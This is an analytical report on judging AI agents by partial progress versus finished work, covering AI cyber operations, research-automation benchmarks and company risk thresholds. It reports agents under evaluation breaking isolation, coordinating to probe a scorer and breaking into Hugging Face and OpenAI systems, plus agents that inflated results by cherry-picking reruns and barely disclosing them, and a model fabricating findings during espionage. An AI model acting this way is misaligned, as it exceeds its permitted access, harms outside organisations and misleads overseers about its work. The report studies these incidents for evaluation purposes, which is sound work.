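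Real products are also harder targets than simulated networks. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, agents try to attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved. Neither model solved any at the top level. GPT-6 Astra did find and exploit several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. A human attacker could use such a flaw even if the agent could do nothing further with it.

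## Cyber operations in which people or other agents filled the gaps

A cyber range tests whether one agent can carry out a whole attack, but real attackers can divide the work. In a 2025 espionage campaign, AI agents did most of the hacking while people made the main decisions and checked the results. In July 2026, hundreds of agents broke into a company by passing their discoveries to one another.

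### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

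Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

| Stage | Claude's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose them |
| Exploring networks | Nearly all | Gave general direction |
| Finding and testing weaknesses | Nearly all | Approved the move to an actual break-in |
| Moving through a network | Most | Reviewed stolen credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
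| Collecting data | Searched it and sorted it by value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | All | None |

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the operator spent more time on the longer jobs, people supplied about 3–5% of the working time. Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10–20%, so the human share depends on how one measures it.

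Every one of these intrusions would score zero if the standard were end-to-end completion without help. But some of the help may not have been necessary. The agent might have made the decision to break in just as well as the operator who approved it, and a spy agency has its own reasons for wanting to choose what to steal. The approvals are therefore weak evidence that Claude could not have continued alone.

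The operators' checking of Claude's work is better evidence of a real gap. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to verify every result it reported, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent working alone could have wasted hours acting on its own false reports.

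The operators also built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks, tracked its progress and moved it from one stage to the next. At about the same time, Irregular found that agents working alone lost track of the networks they were attacking. The framework and a few minutes of a professional's attention seem to have made up for much of that weakness.

The 80–90% figure deserves some scepticism. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of activity, and the report does not list the tasks or their weights. At peak times there were several operations per second, too many for a person to have typed each command. But the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and network scanners worked faster than people long before language models existed, so speed alone cannot show how many of the decisions were Claude's.

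Anthropic was also investigating misuse of its own product and could see only what passed through Claude, so its estimate of the human share would leave out any work that people did elsewhere. The report gives no technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other security teams could compare with their own records. The basic division of labour is plausible, but 80–90% is a rough estimate by one company.

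### The break-in at Hugging Face

No human operator directed the attack in which agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for other agents.

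METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored them, rather than to steal answers.

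The agent that started the board asked whether others had login details that would give access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found and shared some. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it for everyone, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work. That afternoon, about 30 hours after the first credentials appeared, an agent called JAN183411 became able to run commands on the company's servers. It then helped to coordinate the others, many of which specialised in one part of the attack.

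OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that the agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Some agents risked their own tasks to help the group learn about the scorer. They ran experiments that could crash their own runs or make their tasks impossible to finish. "Recruiter" agents looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. A volunteer that crashed would have scored zero on its own task, but hundreds of other agents could use what it had learned.

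### Why a score per agent misses pooled progress

Suppose an attack has four stages and an agent has a 10% chance of passing each one. If 100 agents work separately, each starting at the beginning and stopping at its first failure, the chance that at least one finishes is about 1%. Now suppose the agents share their progress, and each makes one try at whichever stage the group has reached. The group finishes if at least four of the 100 tries succeed, which happens 99% of the time. But no agent passes more than one stage, so an assessor who scored the agents separately would give none of them more than 25%.

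Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found the same effect in an agent that keeps its progress after a failure, but here the progress passes between agents. Passing on progress also makes the end of any one run less important. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. When many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once early on 12 July, their messages remained available to the others.

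The example assumes that failures are independent and that sharing has no downsides. Agents running on the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, and those on the message board sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. One capable agent made two of the most important discoveries, so the attack did not depend on pooling alone.

METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. It says this is hard to judge without further experiments. The obvious one would be to give a single agent the group's total budget, but METR could not do this with the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. METR also says the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied.

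Individual scores can also be too high when agents communicate. Within hours, the group worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of the tasks, and METR believes that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. The agents did not submit these answers because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. If they had, one shared trick could have looked like hundreds of separate successes. When agents can exchange information, an evaluator should score the whole group as one run, with its combined token budget, and record which agent contributed each step.

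OpenAI reports that agents in a separate evaluation run later reused a Hugging Face credential that agents had shared on the board. Agents also compromised OpenAI's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* adds that a different internal model took part on 19 July. If that model relied on discoveries that others had left behind, testing each model separately would not show what it could do with them.

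METR's investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. Commenters on LessWrong's page for the investigation criticised the narrow dates, OpenAI's power to redact the report, and the investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. METR warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The count of about 1,200 agents is more reliable, because it closely matches a simple text search for agents that had used the board. The account of who led whom depends much more on the AI analysts' judgement.

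### Attaching probabilities to attack steps

The non-profit SaferAI has developed risk models that can directly account for an AI's partial ability to carry out an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates how AI changes an attacker's chance of completing each step with whatever help is available, rather than whether an agent can finish the whole attack.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which describes the method, covers nine attack scenarios. The expected harm per year in each one is

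number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per successful attack

The modellers divide the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first estimate each number for a world with little or no AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They combine these estimates in a Bayesian network, which links variables so that the probability of one can depend on the values of others. They then choose indicators of an AI model's ability, such as its scores on the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, experts estimate how a model with those scores would change each number. They do this in a Delphi study, revising their estimates after seeing the group's answers.

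It matters which step of an attack AI improves. In one four-step example, the third step starts with a 10% chance of success and each of the other three starts with 90%.

| Change | Chances at the four steps | Average step | Whole attack | Increase in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 70% | 7.3% | – |
| AI perfects the three easy steps | 1, 1, 0.1, 1 | 77.5% | 10% | 1.37 times |
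| AI raises the hard step to 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 80% | 36.5% | 5 times |
| A specialist always completes the hard step | 0.9, 0.9, 1, 0.9 | 92.5% | 72.9% | 10 times |

The average step score is almost the same in the second and third rows, but the attacker's chance of success is more than three times as high in the third. A test that only counts completed steps would miss most of that difference. The most important factor is whether AI helps with the bottleneck, which fits Rodriguez and colleagues' argument that the main danger is cheaper help with the most demanding stages.

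Help with the bottleneck may also attract more attackers. If ten groups each make 20 attempts a year at the original 7.3% success rate, they succeed about 15 times a year in total. If AI raises the chance of completing the hard step to 50% and twice as many groups try, the total rises to about 146.

The link between test scores and real attack steps is the weak point. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. Some of the experts had objected that a benchmark task they were given had little to do with the step they had to estimate. The team is working on adding evidence from cyber ranges and transcripts, which should help because both show what an agent does between steps.

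A list of attack steps can also leave out the work of connecting them. Anthropic found that higher-risk attackers stood out by building systems that let a model chain the stages of an attack with little human input. MITRE ATT&CK does not yet list this kind of AI orchestration as a technique. A risk model based on ATT&CK could therefore assign the right probability to every step and still miss an improvement in linking the steps.

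*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that few published models describe how AI's cyber abilities might cause harm, and offers one for self-spreading malware. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds.

### The missing count of failures

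A sceptic could reply that both incidents are known because something worked. Anthropic's report gives about 30 targets and a handful of successes, but not the number of attempts at each target or how many other groups tried something similar and failed. "A handful" is also vague, since three successes would be about 10% of the targets and six would be about 20%.

Larger collections of cases may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these accounts because it knew enough about their users' activity to classify their methods, so the users may not be typical of all attackers. In the Hugging Face case, METR studied agents that had found the message board, but most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched probably never found it.

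These incidents can therefore show that a kind of attack is possible, but not how often it works. The bias can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it, because successful attacks that nobody noticed are also missing, and no AI provider monitors an attacker who runs a downloadable model on private machines.

Leaving failed attacks out of the records can even make a risk model underestimate the danger. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 100 succeed, but the records include all the successes and only 100 of the failures. The model would then contain 200 attempts with a 50% success rate, instead of 1,000 with a 10% rate. It would still give the right number of successful attacks today. But if AI raised the real success rate fivefold, 500 attacks would succeed each year, while the model could predict at most 200 because it contains only 200 attempts.

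### Assistance and autonomy in company thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the points at which leading AI companies consider a model's cyber abilities dangerous enough to need further tests or safeguards. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper identifies two core thresholds. A model may reach the first by giving people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and the second by carrying out attacks end to end without human intervention.

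As of January 2026, each of the six companies that the forum lists had at least one cyber threshold that a model could reach without completing an attack alone. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, covers a model that automates either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or only the finding and exploiting of useful software flaws. Meta has separate thresholds for these two abilities. Anthropic's threshold covers models that "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, while Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft refer mainly to the help a model gives an attacker.

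The forum recommends that assessors test for bottlenecks by asking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system or attacking a well-defended target on its own. It advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, but says it is unclear which combination would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Companies must also decide for themselves what counts as "significant" help. The four-step example suggests giving most weight to whichever ability attackers currently find hardest to obtain, rather than counting how many of the five a model has.

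The espionage campaign fits neither core threshold well. Its operators were professionals rather than novices, and they approved each major escalation, so the attacks were not fully autonomous. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that company frameworks generally do not discuss what highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might gain from AI, although such attackers may be able to do the most harm. Elsewhere, its report describes the second risk more broadly, as AI that automates or scales up "portions or the entirety" of an attack, which clearly covers the campaign.

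The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to the autonomy threshold, since no person directed it. Whether it meets the threshold depends on what the companies mean by an AI system. If the 700 cooperating agents are one system, that system broke into a real company without human help, but if each agent is a separate system, perhaps none of them carried out the whole attack.

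## AI research work graded in parts and as a finished product

Unlike an attempt to take over a network, research has no clear point of success. An agent can write working code, run every experiment and produce a polished paper without answering the question it was given. Evaluators can check each part of the research separately, or they can ask an expert whether the finished work is good enough. An agent may score respectably on the parts and still produce nothing the expert would accept.

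### How PaperBench adds up the parts

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agents received each paper and some clarifications from its authors, but could not use the authors' code or see the marking scheme. Each agent had to submit a codebase with one script that ran all the experiments. The testers then ran that script on a clean machine, so an agent could not get credit for numbers it had typed into a file.

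Each paper's marking scheme, which one of the paper's authors helped to write, is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's main contributions. Below it are the separate contributions, then more detailed requirements, and finally "leaves" small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, of three kinds.

| Kind of leaf | What the grader checks | Number | Share |
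|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement something correctly | 3,674 | 44% |
| Execution | The script actually ran a particular experiment | 4,076 | 49% |
| Result match | The output agrees with a particular finding in the paper | 566 | 7% |

Each leaf scores 1 or 0. The score of any branch is the weighted average of the n scores directly below it:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

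Repeating this up to the top of the tree gives the paper's score. The weights reflect each requirement's importance relative to its neighbours, not its difficulty. An agent's overall score is the average over papers, so a paper with 1,963 leaves counts the same as one with 69.

A person needs tens of hours to grade one submission, so Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader, at a cost of about $66 each time. On submissions that people had also graded, it had an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines wrongly awarded and wrongly withheld passes. A perfect grader would score 1, and random guessing scored 0.49.)

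The best agent in the main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. When the testers stopped o1 from ending its runs early and told it to work one step at a time, its score rose to 24.4%. The same changes lowered Claude's score to 16.1%.

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead for the first few hours, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. Taking the best of three attempts favours the humans. Even so, a score of about 40% was evidently good work for a specialist in 48 hours, so an agent does not need 100% to match one.

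These scores are from early 2025 and have little bearing on current agents. By the summer of 2026, agents were doing all the engineering for new research projects without help. Later models may also have seen the original papers' code in training, since almost all of it is online.

### What a middling score can conceal

Suppose a paper makes two equally important contributions. For each one, correct code has a weight of 2, running the experiment has a weight of 1, and matching the result has a weight of 1.

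| What the agent does | Score | Contributions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Writes correct code for both, but none of it runs | 50% | 0 of 2 |
| Reproduces one completely and ignores the other | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Writes and runs everything, but matches no results | 75% | 0 of 2 |

The highest-scoring agent has reproduced nothing. Starace and colleagues note that they could have used only result leaves, since replicating a paper means matching its results. They added the other two kinds of leaf so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. PaperBench scores are therefore useful for tracking progress, but they are not estimates of how often an agent finishes the job.

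Code leaves seem much easier than the rest. o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of the test that grades only the code, without running it, and 24.4% on the full test with the same setup. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.48), so the cheaper test is a poor substitute for the full one.

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoExperiment, a benchmark in which partly correct code is not enough. Agents were given a paper and its code with some key functions removed. They had to rewrite the missing functions, run the experiment and reproduce the result. Their performance fell rapidly as the number of missing functions increased.

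Errors accumulating over a long task would produce such a fall. If any mistake ruins the result, an agent that rewrites each function correctly 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of runs with ten functions missing.

An assessor can also use the number of missing functions to find out how much of the work a person must do before an agent can do the rest. Agents did considerably better with five attempts than with one, and Kim and colleagues suggest adding a verifier to pick out the good attempts. Picking them out is easier when reproducing a paper than when researching a new question, which has no published answer to compare the attempts with.

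### Code that passes its tests

Most coding benchmarks grade agents with automatic tests, which check whether code works but not whether anyone would want to keep it. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compares the two standards on the same code. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours.

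The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs (95% interval 19–57%). METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that the project could not accept any of them without substantial further work, including the four that had passed all the tests.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
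| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole job. Passing the tests therefore indicated real progress, although a person would also need time to read the agent's code before repairing it.

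None of the 15 submissions was acceptable, including the four that passed their tests, but the sample is small. These results are compatible with true acceptance rates of up to about 18% overall and about 53% for code that passes its tests. METR's staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, judged the code, and large, long-running projects like these have unusually strict standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also several generations old.

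How much these faults matter depends on the threat. An intruder's program only needs to work once and doesn't need documentation, so an automatic test is close to the right standard for cyberattacks. In a research group, other people or agents have to build on the code for months, so poor testing will cause trouble later. METR notes that AI systems may eventually need some of these conventions less than people do, but thinks this is somewhat unlikely for large projects.

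### Two unpublished research questions

Reviewing a whole research project is harder than reviewing code. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. But conference reviewing is highly random. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

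Acceptance is even weaker evidence when a developer submits repeatedly. If a developer submits 20 weak papers and each has a 5% chance of being accepted by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be. At the $15 per paper that Kong and colleagues mention, producing all 20 would cost $300.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by running what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. For each question, they asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional money for computing, and full internet access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they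 would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The papers' combined scores for quality, clarity, significance and originality, each marked out of 4, were 8 and 7 out of 16. The authors found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, so these totals do not mean that each agent had written about half of a good paper.

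Both agents started well, understanding the questions and proposing ideas close to the authors' own. But they then tested those ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and treated the negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, or 7% of the available time, and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

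The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, as instructed, and no review recommended acceptance. Many of the reviews raised the same problems that the human authors later did, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of redesigning the experiments. Better error detection would not have been enough here, as in Hu and colleagues' tests, where agents often failed to repair a mistake even after being given its exact location.

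Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding program. Nearly all the same failures occurred, so the first program probably did not cause them. The sample is still only two questions, and two rejections out of two are compatible with a success rate of up to about 78%, so most of the evidence comes from how the agents failed rather than how often. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. That cannot fully explain the rejections, since both papers broke basic submission rules such as the length limit.

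These projects would have been hard to grade with a scheme like PaperBench's, because someone has to list the right experiments in advance, and choosing the experiments was the part the agents did badly.

### Rediscovering a training method

A third way to grade research is to measure how much a discovery improves something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of GPU (AI processor) time and no internet access.

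The score is the agent's improvement over the existing method divided by SDPO's improvement over that method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent's method that scored 51.5 would get 15%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method got 35% on a generous reading, but it also slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

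Both agents had also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Reruns can raise the best score without any improvement in the method because training results vary by chance. If a useless method's results are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention them in its own. An evaluator who accepted the reports would have overstated the agents' progress, and a company using such agents would have to check every result.

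The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of newer models, but they still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also did not match the paper's results when the testers gave it the paper.

This is compatible with the finding by Kirgis and colleagues that their agents had no trouble with the engineering, because getting an experiment to run is easier than getting a new method to work well. A new method takes repeated adjustment, and after each poor result the agent has to decide whether the idea is wrong or only some detail. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was known to work, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations abandoned their most ambitious aims on the first day. In both tests, agents seem to have been worst at judging when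 to persist.

A score of 15% does not mean that an agent is 15% of the way to automating research, because small improvements from known techniques may require no invention, and an agent that had the right idea could go from 15% to 100% at once. The test covers only one discovery, which may have been unusually easy or hard to find. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with other discoveries. They also report that recent models do far better than those from a year earlier.

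### Two-thirds of the requirements and no finished task

Epoch has also tested models on its own everyday work, where employees already know what an acceptable result looks like. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had about as much background information as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model attempted each task once, without human help.

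Epoch graded the AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

They also warn that 65% of the requirements may be much less than 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easier ones. For example, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Such a mistake might affect only a few items in a marking scheme, but it makes the main conclusion wrong.

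Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but still did not produce work that Epoch would accept.

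Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail, no matter how much of Epoch's work models take over. An assessor should therefore track the number of tasks removed as well as the average score.

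### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how well their models handle the companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used the data to argue that benchmark time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam took an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models' 80% horizon on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

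Those ratios depend heavily on the benchmark figure. The 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison is an estimate converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores into a METR-style horizon, not a METR measurement, and METR has few tasks of that length. When the comparison used estimates for the same models as the company data, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

The 26.7-hour figure also looks too high for an 80% horizon. Faisal's figures put the 50% horizon of the strongest models at about 40 hours in November. The table shows two ways of deriving an 80% horizon from that, along with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

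| Source of the 80% horizon | Length | Multiple of OpenAI's 12 minutes | Multiple of Google's 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's estimate for the leading models | 26.7 h | 133 | 177 |
| 40-hour 50% horizon, constant failure rate | about 13 h | 64 | 85 |
| 40-hour 50% horizon, curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's | about 4 h | 19 | 26 |
| METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 | about 1 h 10 min | 6 | 8 |

Recent models have had shallow curves, so the third row is probably the most realistic. A 19- or 26-fold gap is still large, but differences in how people measure human time could account for much of it. METR times people who are new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than regular maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's 12 minutes is the time its own staff would need, an outsider might take 1 to 3.6 hours. The top of that range is close to the four-hour benchmark horizon.

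The measured horizon also depends on how work is scored. Automatic tests passed some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code that METR's reviewers rejected, so a company that counts only usable work will measure a shorter horizon than a benchmark does. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as described, an objection Naam lists among the responses to the argument. If 10% of internal tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a curve like Opus 4.6's, that alone would cut the 80% horizon by more than two-thirds. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

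Some of the gap is probably real. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to grade them, while work inside a company is messier. This fits Epoch's results and METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length. The internal figures are also more relevant to research automation, since they come from the work that agents would take over.

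Even by the internal figures, agents can sometimes complete jobs longer than 12 minutes. An agent that succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks would succeed on half of tasks lasting about 37 minutes if its failure rate were constant, or about two hours if its success rate fell as gradually with task length as Opus 4.6's. Staff who can check results quickly may find those longer jobs worth delegating.

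According to Naam's evidence, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend and the AI 2027 forecast would predict. This slower growth is harder to attribute to differences in tasks, timing or scoring, because a fixed difference would shorten every measurement by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged.

A difference that changes over time could still explain the apparent slowdown. As agents improve, staff may give them harder jobs of the same length, which would hold down the measured horizon. Agents may also be improving mainly on long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon more than the 80% one. Four months of data from one company are not enough to distinguish these explanations from a real slowdown. OpenAI could test them by running each new model on the same set of past internal tasks, using completion times from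 both its own staff and outsiders.

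## Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research acceleration

An agent can speed up a research project without being able to finish one. During 2026, Anthropic and METR, which reviews some of the company's risk assessments, paid increasing attention to how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not only to whether AI could do all of it.

### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more capable. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it under the July 2026 version. One is full automation, meaning a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is acceleration, which has four parts:

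- Anthropic observes or expects "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate.
- The baseline covers both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

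The doubling only has to be expected, with AI as a plausible cause, so Anthropic could meet this threshold well before anyone could prove that AI had doubled the pace of progress. The policy also says that doubling progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates,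 and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. All three companies count acceleration as well as full automation, but Anthropic sets its threshold at a twofold acceleration, OpenAI sets its at fivefold, and Google DeepMind gives no figure.

### The gap in Anthropic's February argument

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. It objected in part that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this speedup could contribute to the same harm.

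METR also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In an updated review, METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate a key field, as did the lack of public reports of it doing so. That evidence mainly concerns full automation, so it does not fully answer METR's own objection. Anthropic addressed acceleration in April, in the system card (the report it publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It said that AI's contribution was "well short of" a doubling and was mostly to engineering rather than research judgment, but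 it did not publish the method behind this estimate.

### Tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2

In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, so METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its ability. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

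METR's own tests then made up less of the evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Claude Opus 5.5, in September, METR asked whether using the model would "dramatically" accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had met any threshold in its policies.

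In observations dated 23 September, METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR's main evidence from its own testing was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. That assessment is consistent with the failures of other recent agents on whole research projects.

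### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

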